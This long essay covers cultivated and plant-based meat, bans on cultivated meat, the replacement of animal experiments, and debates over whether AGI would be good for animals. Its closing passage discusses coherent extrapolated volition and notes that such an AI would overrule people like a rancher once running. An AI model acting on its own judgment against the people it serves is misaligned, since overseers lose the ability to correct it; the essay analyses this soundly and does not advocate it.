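Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells. They take a small sample and feed it amino acids, sugars, fats, vitamins and salts in a tank called a bioreactor. Some add an edible scaffold to give the cells the structure of a steak. The first cultivated burger cost $325,000 in 2013, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026).

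The cost of the liquid that feeds the cells used to be the main obstacle. The Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) says that this cost has fallen by more than 99 per cent in a decade, and that several companies now pay 20 cents a litre or less. The institute promotes these products, but it acknowledges that the remaining problem is building large, sterile factories at a reasonable price. Most companies use bioreactors smaller than 1,000 litres. The Australian company Vow has a 20,000-litre bioreactor, with which it can produce at most a few hundred tons of quail a year.

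Believer Meats built a much larger plant in North Carolina for $154 million, designed to make over 10,000 tons a year. It went bankrupt in 2025, weeks after getting permission to operate. The world produces about 361 million tonnes of meat a year, so replacing 1 per cent of it would take:

3.61 million tonnes ÷ 10,000 tonnes per plant ≈ 360 plants

360 plants × $154 million ≈ $55 billion

Investors have put $3.4 billion into cultivated meat companies since 2016, but only $74 million of that came in 2025. Later factories may be much cheaper, since one company, Vow, says its custom-built bioreactor cost 80 per cent less than a standard one. But only three companies kept up steady sales in 2025.

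Plant-based products are far ahead in sales. *2026 State of the Industry report*, GFI's companion volume on plant-based food (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026), puts world retail sales of plant-based meat and seafood at $6.6 billion in 2025, three times the 2015 figure. American sales have been falling. If conventional meat sold for an average of only $3 a kilogram, the world's output would be worth over a trillion dollars, and plant-based sales would equal about 0.6 per cent of that.

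### What people choose when the price is the same

Most plant-based meat costs more than the meat it imitates, so we can't tell from current sales whether a substitute would be enough. Researchers have tried to remove this difference by asking people to choose between burgers, or between ground beef products, at equal prices. Peter Slade (2018) did this in Canada, and Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk (2020) in the United States.

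| Study | Beef | Plant-based | Cultivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slade, Canada | 65% | 21% | 11% |
| Van Loo and colleagues, United States | 72% | 23% | 5% |

In the American study, most participants chose beef even when the alternatives cost half as much. Cutting prices would probably greatly increase sales of the alternatives, but most people would still choose beef. The choices were hypothetical, and almost none of the participants could have tasted cultivated meat, so they were partly reacting to its name.

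Taste accounts for some of the resistance. In 2025 the research group NECTAR gave 122 plant-based products to 2,684 people in blind tests alongside the animal versions. Only 20 of the products matched or beat the animal version for at least half the tasters. Jacob Peacock (2023) of Rethink Priorities reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that plant-based meat would not replace most meat even if it matched meat on price, taste and convenience. Familiarity, identity and distrust of processed food also affect what people buy.

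Tractors faced much less of this resistance. A farmer wanted a ploughed field and didn't mind what pulled the plough, whereas many diners care that their beef came from a cow.

### Banning the substitute

The beef industry takes the price argument seriously. Collin Duprel, a South Dakota beef producer quoted in *Duprel* (Heidelberger 2026), says lab-grown meat could succeed without matching a good steak, as long as it costs less than ground beef. He worries about an alternative at $4 a pound when hamburger costs over $7. No company sells cultivated beef for close to that price, but legislators have already acted.

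Florida became the first American state to ban cultivated meat in 2024, and its governor presented the law as protecting farmers. Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska have also passed bans, while Indiana and Texas have suspended sales for two years. In South Dakota, the sponsor of a permanent ban told colleagues that she feared the destruction of the livestock industry, according to Aberdeen Insider's *Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability*. The governor vetoed that bill in 2026, saying that lawmakers shouldn't ban a product because they don't like it, and then signed a five-year ban. Italy and Hungary have national bans.

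In March 2026 a federal appeals court left Florida's ban on lab-grown meat in force. Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026) reports that the court compared it to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat. States can therefore use the same power to ban a food for the sake of animals or to ban one that might spare them. Other claims against the Florida law remain open, and companies challenged the Texas suspension before another appeals court in the autumn, as Protein Report's *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food* (2026) describes.

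Elsewhere the market is slowly opening. Singapore, the United States and Australia allow sales, and Upside Foods began selling its chicken in California restaurants in November 2026. Britain has approved Ivy Farm's beef for pet food. *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation* (Astley, 2026) reports that a new agreement with the EU lets Britain keep control of its own safety assessments. The first cultivated products for people could go on sale in Britain in 2027.

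These bans barely affect voters today, since there is so little cultivated meat to buy, and some may be mostly symbolic. They may also not last. Dairy interests once persuaded American legislators to tax margarine and restrict its colour, and Wisconsin kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967, but people bought margarine anyway. Still, anyone who expects technology to make politics unnecessary has to explain how it will overcome opposition from legislators who want to protect farmers.

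### Condemning what one no longer needs

A substitute might also change people's morals after it changes what they buy. The meat paradox experiments suggest that people play down animals' minds because they eat them. If so, people who have stopped eating animals for some other reason should find it easier to see the practice as wrong. Australia turned against whaling after its own industry had closed. City horses may be another case. When they hauled freight, reformers asked for lighter loads and drinking troughs. In 2021, long after trucks had taken over that work, Chicago banned horse-drawn carriages.

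But both cases have a simpler explanation. A shrinking industry has fewer workers and owners to oppose a ban, so a ban can pass even if nobody's moral views have changed. Sometimes a product also disappears without any moral change. Few people who eat cheese know that rennet used to come from calves, and the switch to other sources doesn't seem to have made them care more about calves.

Surveys that follow the same people over time could help distinguish these explanations. If giving up a product makes people more critical of it, each person's disapproval should rise after they stop buying it. If moral concern comes first, disapproval should rise before they stop. If the industry has only lost its political influence, a ban should become easier to pass without much change in individual views.

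An even better test would be an experiment in which researchers gave some households free substitutes for chicken for a year and gave others grocery vouchers of the same value. If the substitutes only displace chicken, the first group will buy less of it but think about animals much as before. If needing chicken less makes people readier to condemn how farmers raise chickens, that group should also become more supportive of welfare laws, perhaps even for pigs, though the experiment didn't replace pork. After the free deliveries ended, the researchers could check whether those views lasted among people who went back to buying chicken.

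## Can animal experiments be replaced?

Animal experiments produce information, so a replacement only has to give results that scientists and regulators trust. Some replacements already do, particularly in tests for skin and eye damage, but such tests account for a tiny fraction of the animals used in laboratories.

### The 3Rs

In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which set out three ways to make experiments less harmful. Researchers now call them the 3Rs.

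- Replacement means getting the answer without live animals. In the 1950s, laboratories tested for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into a toad and waiting to see if it laid eggs. In the 1960s a test-tube method made the toads unnecessary, though animals still supplied the antibodies for it.
- Reduction means using fewer animals to answer the same question. Suppose a study gives a drug to three groups of 20 rats and leaves a fourth group of 20 untreated. If researchers can use records of untreated rats from earlier studies, they need 60 rats instead of 80. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) recommends this for some drug studies.
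- Refinement means causing less suffering. For Russell and Burch, anaesthesia was the greatest single advance of this kind. Another is to end a poisoning test when an animal is clearly ill, without waiting for it to die.

The ideas were older than the name. In 1831, the physiologist Marshall Hall called for scientists to regulate their own experiments (Clutton, 2020, *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics*). He thought nobody should experiment if observation would answer the question, or needlessly repeat other people's work.

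Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which replaced the 1876 Act, required officials to weigh the likely harm to animals against the likely benefit, and to refuse a licence if a method without animals would work. The EU's Directive 2010/63 then required all member states to apply the 3Rs and set the eventual goal of full replacement as soon as it is scientifically possible.

### What the latest figures count

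The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) and the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) give the latest British and European totals. The American total comes from APHIS.

| Place and year | Official total | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 2025 | 2.54 million procedures | Fish and amphibian larvae; nearly all invertebrates; animals bred but killed without a procedure |
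| EU and Norway, 2023 | 7.97 million animals | Animals used only to create or maintain genetically altered strains; animals bred but never used |
| United States, fiscal 2025 | 751,355 animals | Most rats and mice; fish; farm animals in agricultural research |

These totals aren't comparable. Nearly half the British procedures only involved breeding genetically altered animals, which the European total leaves out. Without them, Britain carried out 1.32 million. PETA's *EU Statistics Reveal Millions of Animals Still Suffering in Laboratories* (2026) puts the European figure at about 9.07 million procedures with breeding included. The European total also includes Norway. EARA's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research* gives 6.42 million animals for the EU alone, so Norway used about 1.55 million, presumably mostly fish.

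The American total includes 121,381 animals that laboratories held but didn't use, and 2,189 walruses, which researchers presumably studied in the wild. But it leaves out nearly all the rats and mice, and Carbone and his critics disagree about how many there are, so nobody can say whether American laboratories are using fewer animals overall.

The omissions can be large. In Germany, BfR's *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time* reports 1.95 million animals for 2024, including those killed for their organs or tissue. PETBOOK's *Number of test animals in 2024 at lowest level in years* adds that laboratories bred and killed another 1.1 million without using them. Many of these had not inherited the mutation the researchers wanted.

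### Did the 3Rs bring the numbers down?

The number of animal procedures in Britain fell from 1987 to 2001, rose to a peak in 2015 and has mostly fallen since. The 2025 total is the lowest under the 1986 Act. The rise came largely from breeding genetically altered mice, which scientists couldn't do in 1959. A new technique can therefore increase animal use even if every licence holder follows the 3Rs. It is hard to credit the recent fall to the 3Rs alone, because research priorities also shift, as the Royal Society of Biology's *2024 national statistics on the use of animals in science released* (2025) notes.

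European figures are more useful because they break down uses by type of test. An animal that researchers use twice counts as two uses.

| Test | Uses in 2018 | Uses in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye irritation | 840 | 334 | −60% |
| Fever-causing contaminants | 29,815 | 17,770 | −40% |
| Skin irritation | 3,998 | 2,816 | −30% |
| Skin sensitisation (allergy) | 37,606 | 29,365 | −22% |
| Repeated doses | 79,310 | 54,293 | −32% |
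| Reproductive toxicity | 58,562 | 84,259 | +44% |
| Developmental toxicity | 63,271 | 89,010 | +41% |

The first four tests have accepted replacements, and all four declined. But repeated-dose tests, which have no general replacement, fell about as much as skin irritation tests, so the declines alone don't prove that replacements caused them. The increases are probably partly due to regulators asking chemical companies for safety data missing from their registrations.

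The total number of animal uses fell by about 900,000 over the five years. Skin and eye tests account for only about 10,000 of that decline. Quality control, mostly checks on batches of vaccines and other medicines, accounts for about 370,000, and the Commission links much of this drop to new methods. So the 3Rs have probably reduced the total, mainly by reducing the use of animals in these routine checks.

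They also seem to have changed what happens to the animals. Procedures that researchers classed as severe fell from nearly 11 per cent of European uses in 2018 to under 9 per cent in 2023. In Britain they fell from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent of experimental procedures in a single year, a drop so fast that the end of one or two projects may explain much of it.

Scientists may still use animals after a replacement has been accepted. They can make monoclonal antibodies, which bind to one chosen target, either in cell cultures or in the fluid that builds up in the abdomen of a mouse with a tumour. Britain recorded no use of the mouse method in 2025. The EU recorded 35,981 uses in 2023, almost all in France, and 95 per cent were severe.

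### Cells, chips and chemical structures

The simplest replacements use cells. To test for skin irritation, a technician puts the chemical on a small piece of human skin grown in a dish, washes it off and later measures how many cells are alive. If half or fewer survive, the chemical counts as an irritant.

Skin allergy develops in several steps, so it needs more than one test. A chemical that causes it usually binds to proteins in the skin, triggers a response in skin cells and then activates immune cells. Laboratories can test each step separately and accept the result that at least two of the three tests give. The OECD, whose testing guidelines governments in many countries accept, approved this approach in a 2021 guideline, which it extended in 2025 to cover estimates of how strong an allergen is.

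An organ chip is a small device in which fluid flows past living human cells. These cells behave more like cells in the body than those in a still dish do. Lorna Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested a liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on patients were already known. It identified 87 per cent of the harmful drugs and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones. But 27 drugs is a small sample, and several of the researchers worked for the chip's manufacturer.

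Other methods need no new laboratory work on the chemical. A structure-based model is trained on chemicals that scientists have already tested, and it predicts a new chemical's effects from features of its molecule, such as its size or the atoms it contains. Researchers used this approach in October 2025 to predict whether at least half of a swallowed dose reaches the bloodstream. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* reports a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, which is the average of the success rates on chemicals above and below the cutoff. Earlier models scored between 71 and 82 per cent on similar measures, so progress on this problem has been slow. Predicting absorption matters because a cell test shows what concentration is harmful, but researchers must still work out what dose would produce that concentration in a person.

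Read-across predicts a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals. Companies registering chemicals in Europe use it more than any other method without new animal tests. Traditionally an expert picks the comparison chemicals and argues that they are similar enough. In 2018, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, automated this. They described each molecule by which of 881 structural features it has. The similarity of two molecules is:

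similarity = features both have ÷ features either has

One of their examples is 1-decene, an oily liquid used to make lubricants. Its closest neighbour with the hazard they were predicting is 1,7-octadiene, and its closest neighbour without it is myrcene, which occurs in hops. Suppose 1-decene has 60 of the features and 1,7-octadiene has 62, of which they share 59. Suppose myrcene has 64 and also shares 59 with 1-decene. Then:

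1,7-octadiene: 59 ÷ (60 + 62 − 59) = 59 ÷ 63 ≈ 0.94

Myrcene: 59 ÷ (60 + 64 − 59) = 59 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.91

The chemical most similar to 1-decene has the hazard, so 1-decene is predicted to have it too. The margin is narrow, but every other chemical in their data that is at least 90 per cent similar to 1-decene also had the hazard, which makes the prediction more believable. Their software converted such similarities into a probability that a chemical is hazardous. For skin allergy, it classified chemicals as hazardous at 50 per cent or more and safe at 43 per cent or less, and left those in between unclassified.

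Molecules that look alike can still act differently in the body. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, a review from December 2025, describes how researchers now also check whether two chemicals have similar effects on cells, such as switching on the same genes. European food safety guidance issued in 2025 has helped standardise read-across.

### The claim that software beat animal tests

The 2018 study became famous for a second, more powerful model, which also used existing data on each chemical's other hazards. Luechtefeld and colleagues built a database of about 81,000 chemicals, mostly from European registrations and public American sources. The registrations also showed that companies had tested two chemicals in rabbits' eyes more than 90 times each, partly because countries used to demand their own data and competitors didn't share theirs.

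The repeats let the researchers check how often a second animal test agreed with the first. In the table, "hazards caught" is the share of hazardous chemicals identified as hazardous, and "safe chemicals cleared" is the share of non-hazardous chemicals identified as safe.

| Hazard | Hazards caught: repeat animal test | Hazards caught: software | Safe chemicals cleared: repeat animal test | Safe chemicals cleared: software |
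|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous if swallowed | 87% | 94% | 97% | 86% |
| Poisonous through skin | 65% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Eye irritation | 75% | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| Skin allergy (guinea pigs) | 70% | 80% | 95% | 96% |

A 2019 summary, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, reports that the software had an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent on six common tests, against 81 per cent for repeating the animal test. The rabbit test is evidently a poorer standard than most people would assume, since repeating it missed a quarter of the chemicals flagged the first time. But for eye irritation the software did better mainly by calling more chemicals hazardous, and it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones, compared with 8 per cent for a repeat test. A company that lost a useful ingredient that way might well return to testing on rabbits.

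The comparison has more basic problems. The software predicted each chemical's official classification, not what the chemical does to people. Regulators had based some classifications on read-across, so the software was partly predicting the conclusions of experts who had used the same method. It also had far more chemicals to work with than the few hundred in each set of repeated tests, and it could use a chemical's known hazards, while a newly invented chemical's hazards wouldn't be known yet.

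Outsiders couldn't easily check the work, because the researchers shared the database and models only with collaborators. Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests* quotes Mike Rasenberg of the European Chemicals Agency, who welcomed the study but said "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer". Even so, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports that Australia's new chemicals legislation included the method.

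### What still needs animals

Non-animal methods have succeeded for skin irritation, skin allergy and eye irritation, which involve damage where the chemical touches the body or a chain of events that scientists understand well. In a repeated-dose study, by contrast, rats may eat a chemical every day for three months while researchers look for damage to any organ. The liver may turn a harmless chemical into one that injures the kidneys. Tests for developmental toxicity must also account for the placenta and a foetus that the chemical may harm only during a few days of pregnancy.

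The European Commission accepts that it is unrealistic to expect a single new test to match these studies. It wants regulators to judge safety differently, by combining cell tests and computer models to decide whether people would be protected well enough. It lists cell tests for malformations and for harm to the developing brain among the short- and medium-term possibilities, but these tests cover only parts of what researchers look for in an animal study.

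Replacing an animal test can also require more animals for a while. Ireland used 145 rabbits to detect fever-causing contaminants in 2018 and 1,834 in 2023. The Commission links the latest increase to work on validating the replacement test.

### What governments have promised

Britain banned cosmetics testing on animals in 1998. The EU banned it in stages, and in 2013 it also banned selling cosmetics newly tested on animals elsewhere. Chemical safety law could still require animal tests on cosmetic ingredients to protect factory workers and the environment. In 2023 Britain stopped licensing these tests for chemicals used only in cosmetics, and it recorded none in 2025.

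In the United States, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 of 2022 removed a requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials, but didn't ban animal tests. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. That December it proposed guidance that would cut long studies in monkeys for many of these antibodies. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said in July 2025 that it would no longer issue calls for proposals restricted to animal research, though scientists can still apply for money to use animals.

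The British government's strategy of November 2025 sets dates for replacing particular animal tests. Regulators were to stop relying on rabbits to test for fever-causing contaminants by the end of 2025, and on animals to test for skin and eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026. The government also promised to end licences for using the forced swim test to study depression, in which researchers put a mouse in water it can't escape from. Home Office figures for 2025 record no procedures for the contaminant or irritation tests, 31 for skin allergy and at most 40 forced swims that weren't memory tests. The first targets therefore affect about 70 of 1.32 million experimental procedures, partly because laboratories had already switched to other methods.

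Reducing the use of dogs and monkeys will be harder. The strategy aims to cut their use in certain drug studies by at least 35 per cent by 2030. But in 2025 British procedures on dogs rose by 9 per cent and those on monkeys by 15 per cent, mostly to meet safety rules.

The EU roadmap, published in June 2026, makes more than 30 recommendations for chemical testing. The Commission promises to adopt or propose the legal changes for the short-term recommendations by the end of 2029, but gives no date for ending all animal tests. It also requires new methods to protect people as well as the current ones do. The roadmap doesn't cover vaccines, other biological medicines or most research. Toxicity and other safety tests made up only 5.7 per cent of animal uses in Europe in 2023, so even if they all ended, laboratories would still use animals about 7.6 million times a year.

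### Ethics, cost and poor predictions

Ethical concern seems to have mattered most for cosmetics. The EU's ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics took effect before there were replacements for repeated-dose or reproductive tests. Shoppers gave up little, because companies could keep using thousands of existing ingredients. The 2026 roadmap began with a petition against cosmetics testing that more than 1.2 million people signed.

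For medicines, the poor predictions and cost of animal tests seem to matter more. The FDA justified its roadmap partly by pointing out that over 90 per cent of drugs that look safe and effective in animals are never approved. In 2006 a British trial gave six men an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at about 500 times the dose, and all six suffered organ failure. Monoclonal antibodies often act on human proteins that differ from an animal's, so they are a sensible place to start replacing animal tests.

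The 90 per cent figure doesn't show that animal tests are useless. Many drugs fail because they don't work well enough, and the figure leaves out dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped before any person took them. The Commission gives both ethics and industrial competitiveness as reasons to replace animal tests, and predicts that the new methods could be faster and cheaper. The long use of the mouse method for making antibodies suggests that habit can keep an animal method in use despite both reasons.

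Public pressure fits both explanations, since Gallup's polls don't show why Americans have turned against animal testing.

### The researchers' case

Scientists who use animals argue that tests on cells can't show everything a drug does to a whole body. A chip can show that a drug harms liver cells, but not that it raises blood pressure, disturbs sleep or makes a mother neglect her young. Harry Olson and colleagues (2000) examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic to people and found that animal studies had shown 71 per cent of the human toxicities. Animal studies missed the other 29 per cent, but a new method would have to do at least as well across every organ to replace them. The study couldn't show how often animal tests give false alarms, because it included only drugs that had harmed people.

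Some research is also for animals' benefit. In Britain, 91 per cent of experimental procedures on birds are for applied research, mainly into animal diseases. A vaccine for chickens eventually has to be tried on chickens, although many of the chickens it protects will live on factory farms.

The argument that animals are still needed is strongest for basic research, which accounts for 54 per cent of Britain's experimental procedures. Toxicologists can check a new method against chemicals whose effects they already know, but a neuroscientist studying how a mouse forms a memory has no known results to check against. A computer model can include only what somebody has already discovered or guessed. Cell cultures and brain scans of human volunteers can answer some of these questions. Others depend on changing a living brain and seeing what the animal then does, and opponents of animal research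 have most reason to oppose these experiments.

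## Would a future shaped by human values treat animals well?

Several writers have tried to forecast how people will treat animals once AGI has transformed the economy, though nobody has direct evidence. In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). One participant put the chance that it is true at about 30 per cent, two put it at about 70 per cent, and another refused to give a number.

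They all had the same history to work from but reached different answers, partly because they extrapolated different trends and partly because they disagreed about whose values an advanced AI would act on.

### Four arguments from the record

The most hopeful argument starts from what people say about animals:

1. Over two centuries, people in many countries have come to say that animals matter, and have passed laws against cruelty.
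2. AGI could make people richer and safer, which would leave them more room to care about others.
3. So people will go on to treat animals better.

Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at the charity Rethink Priorities, argued in *AGI & Animals Symposium*, a live discussion hosted by Tremlett (2026), that growing concern for animals doesn't reliably bring better treatment. Wealthy societies industrialised animal farming over the same period in which they reported more concern for animals. The claim that concern has grown is also less certain than it seems, since American support for a slaughterhouse ban barely changed between 2017 and 2021.

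Anthis and Paez argue that people who care about the long-term future should prioritize expanding the moral circle, ideally to all sentient beings, rather than rely on the trend continuing by itself. Their reason is that an enormous number of future beings could suffer if left out of the circle. They cite evidence that concern for one neglected group makes concern for others easier. That seems true of some groups, but people's affection for dogs has done little to improve the treatment of pigs. Anthis and Paez also warn that the circle can expand too far, for example by including things that can't be harmed, to the detriment of beings that can.

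The main pessimistic argument looks at technology:

1. Since the 1920s, new feeds, drugs and breeds have let farmers raise far more animals at lower cost, mostly in worse conditions.
2. People will use AGI mainly for human purposes, as they used those inventions.
3. So AGI will lead people to harm more animals.

Some early uses of AI on farms fit this pattern. Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?* describes a shrimp producer that used a Microsoft system to raise its output per acre by 50 per cent, presumably by crowding the shrimps more closely. Other companies sell software that detects chickens' distress calls or warns a sow when she is about to crush a piglet. But Lewis Bollard, who wrote the newsletter, doubts that an industry unwilling to pay for air conditioning will spend much on sensors for the animals' benefit.

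The best reply is that technology has harmed animals when using them was the cheapest way to get something, and people have stopped using them when it wasn't, as when tractors replaced animals for ploughing. Bollard thinks AI can make factory farming only so much more efficient, because a chicken's body limits what a farmer can do with it. Producers who start from animal, plant or fungal cells have many more options. Bollard is therefore pessimistic about the next few years and somewhat more hopeful about the longer run. If this is right, the trend could reverse even if people's concern for animals doesn't grow.

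A third argument relies on wealth:

1. Factory farms treat animals badly mainly because treating them well costs more.
2. AGI could make people so rich that they would hardly notice the extra cost.
3. More people want animals to live well than want them to suffer.
4. So people will pay for animals to live well, or will choose food that doesn't come from animals.

Suppose a household has an annual income of $50,000 and spends $500 of it on chicken. If better standards raised that bill by 37.5 per cent, the household would pay about $188 more, or 0.4 per cent of its income. If its income rose a hundredfold and chicken stayed the same price, the extra cost would be 0.004 per cent of its income.

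But 0.4 per cent is already a small share, and most households that could afford it don't pay it. As Bollard says, the world has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over. Getting richer has also usually led people to eat more meat at first, as it did in China. Still, the argument has some force if most people's concern for animals is weak but sincere, because even a weak concern can change what people do when there are few obstacles. Cost isn't the only obstacle, though, and a hundredfold rise in income wouldn't by itself change anyone's tastes or habits.

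The last argument is about timing:

1. Advanced AI may let whoever holds power make society's governing values very hard to change.
2. Most people's present values tolerate factory farming.
3. The powerful may lock in those values before they improve.
4. So people could treat animals badly for an extremely long time.

Elif Özdemir, commenting in the main debate thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), suggested that trillions of animals might have been spared factory farming if the Industrial Revolution had begun in a society that cared about animals, perhaps a vegetarian one. The values people happened to hold when they gained new powers made a great difference.

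But people can lock in a value without locking in a practice. Someone who dislikes cruelty and likes cheap chicken could keep both attitudes forever and still stop buying farmed chicken if the same meat were available from another source. Locking in laws could be more dangerous. The American government already buys surplus farm products to support farmers, and if an AI system enforced a rule like that indefinitely, companies might keep farming animals after shoppers had lost interest in the meat.

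Lock-in could also favour animals. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, said in the live discussion that people at the AI company Anthropic seem much more sympathetic to animals than the public. Animals might then do better if Anthropic's staff fixed the values of the first AGI than if its owners could use it however they liked. This gives little reason for optimism, since the outcome would depend on which company built AGI first.

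### Would factory farms survive?

Some forecasters have put numbers on the arguments about technology and wealth. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80 per cent chance that someone will develop cultivated meat good enough to compete, and a 70 per cent chance that it will then displace factory farming. A critic accepts the first figure, at least if transformative AI arrives, but lowers the second to 40 per cent:

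80% × 70% = 56%

80% × 40% = 32%

The two of them agree about the science but disagree about what people would eat. The critic mainly argues that any AI able to make cultivated meat cheap would make farmed meat cheap too. Robots could build and run both chicken sheds and cultivated meat factories, feed would cost less, and a better understanding of biology would help breeders as much as it helped people growing cells.

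Once farmed and cultivated meat are both almost free, people will eat whichever they prefer. If a millionaire could buy a year's supply of farmed meat for $10 or of cultivated meat for $10.25, the 25 cents wouldn't affect the decision, and it wouldn't if the prices were reversed. Cultivated meat may not be cheaper for every species anyway. Beef cattle use much of their feed to stay alive and grow bones, but farmed shrimps need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, so growing shrimp from cells would save much less feed.

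Current preferences support the critic, since in the studies of equally priced burgers only 5 to 11 per cent of people chose the cultivated one. But those people had never tasted it, and tastes can change a lot in a generation, as they did in South Korea over dog meat. Lee Wall, another participant in the live discussion, suspects that the best possible meat, or something people would enjoy more, can be made without animals suffering. If so, an advanced AI might eventually find a product that most people prefer. The 40 per cent seems reasonable if people's tastes stay much as they are, but too low if they have centuries to change.

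The critic's 32 per cent is the chance that most meat will come from something other than a living animal, which still leaves room for a lot of farming. If 60 per cent of meat came from cells and people ate twice as much meat as they do now, farms would produce 80 per cent as much as today:

2 × 40% = 80%

McKay breaks the problem into more steps. As an illustration rather than a prediction, she supposes a 95 per cent chance that AGI solves the science of cultivated meat, 85 per cent that factories can produce it affordably, 50 per cent that regulators speed up, 40 per cent that political opposition eases and 70 per cent that consumers accept it. Then:

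95% × 85% × 50% × 40% × 70% ≈ 11%

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. But success at one step would probably make success at the others more likely, because an AI that transformed biology would also change politics and shopping. If the steps were as closely correlated as possible, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be 40 per cent, the figure for the hardest step. McKay's example therefore supports a range of 11 to 40 per cent better than it supports the single figure of 11 per cent.

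Her choice of the hardest steps seems sound. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* also predicts that institutions and consumers will become the main obstacle if AI speeds up the laboratory work. Bollard similarly said, in an interview described in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, that cultural and political barriers will remain even if AGI invents excellent alternatives to meat. Several American states have already banned cultivated meat.

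Many people who work on AI safety think these calculations describe a world that won't exist. They expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and then to changes much larger than new food. Minds might run on computers and have no need to eat. A company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots, because making the planet habitable for human miners who eat meat would be far too expensive. People with that much power over matter and energy would have much better ways to get what they want than farming animals. On this view, factory farming would disappear along with most of the present economy, whatever people thought about the treatment of animals.

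The reply is that efficiency depends on what people want. Eating soya is already more efficient than feeding it to chickens, but most people prefer chicken. Some people might keep farms out of nostalgia or to preserve a way of life, and others might keep animals for research or materials. Biological humans and their farms could also remain on Earth for centuries while machines settled the rest of the galaxy. Aidan Kankyoku, who wrote one of the debate's main posts, thinks that people who moved to other planets would be more likely to take factory farming with them than wild nature. Bollard and several commenters doubt it, because animals are a cumbersome way to feed a space colony.

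Someone can accept both the critic's forecast and the view that the future will be too strange for farms. The 32 per cent applies only if humans as we know them continue to exist. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a future so different that it contains no farms, and a 50 per cent chance of a more familiar one in which the critic is right. Then the chance that factory farming ends is:

50% + 50% × 32% = 66%

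The answer therefore depends at least as much on how strange the future will be as on how people feel about cultivated meat. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that AI safety researchers have thought about this more carefully than animal campaigners. Perhaps they have, but the researchers may also be too confident about a world nobody has seen, and campaigners have more experience of how reluctant people are to give up meat.

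Wild animals could matter more than farmed ones, because there are so many of them. Nobody knows whether their lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. If they do, people could make things much worse by spreading wildlife to other planets, or much better by using AGI to reduce hunger and disease in the wild. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, worries that most people ignore suffering in nature and so would never ask AGI to reduce it. Michael Dickens, who wrote several of the debate's posts, argues in *The resource constraints argument for why aligned ASI wouldn't be bad for animals* that people are unlikely to devote a large part of the universe to wilderness, since they have cleared much of the Earth's wild land for things they wanted more. He doesn't call the argument decisive. A participant called Jo thinks that human-friendly AGI would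 be good for animals in most scenarios, but that the few in which people fill other planets with wildlife could be bad enough to outweigh the rest.

### Present values, idealised values and other animals' values

An AI that served people's present values would probably help them keep using animals roughly as they do now. If it served their idealised values, the result would be harder to predict.

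In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI around idealised human values, an approach he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act on the wishes they turned out to share. It would estimate, for example, what a man who eats pork every day would want if he had seen the farm, understood what the pig could feel and examined his own reasons. If nearly everyone would oppose factory farming under these conditions, the AI would end it. If people would still be divided, the AI would have no shared wish to act on, and factory farming might continue.

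Many people in the debate expected reflection to help animals. Someone who objects to torturing dogs but buys factory-farmed pork has inconsistent views, and on reflection might resolve the inconsistency in the pig's favour. A commenter called Camille struggled to imagine a sound process of reflection that would ignore animals, unless it turned out that animals aren't sentient or that torturing them is fine. There is a little evidence for this view, as a university class on the ethics of eating meat persuaded some students and slightly changed what they bought.

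There are also reasons to doubt that a future shaped by human values would treat animals well. People who notice that they care more about dogs than pigs can resolve the inconsistency by caring less about dogs instead of more about pigs. Facts change only the opinions that rest on them, and the belief that any life is better for a hen than no life doesn't rest on facts. Reflection doesn't always lead to moral concern for animals either, since Kant reflected for longer than most people ever will and still classed animals as things.

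People might also reject the result. If an AI told a rancher that a wiser version of him would be vegan, he might stop trusting the AI rather than give up ranching. Coherent extrapolated volition wouldn't require his agreement once it was running, but people like him would first have to let someone build it. They have little reason to do so if they suspect it will overrule what they care about most.

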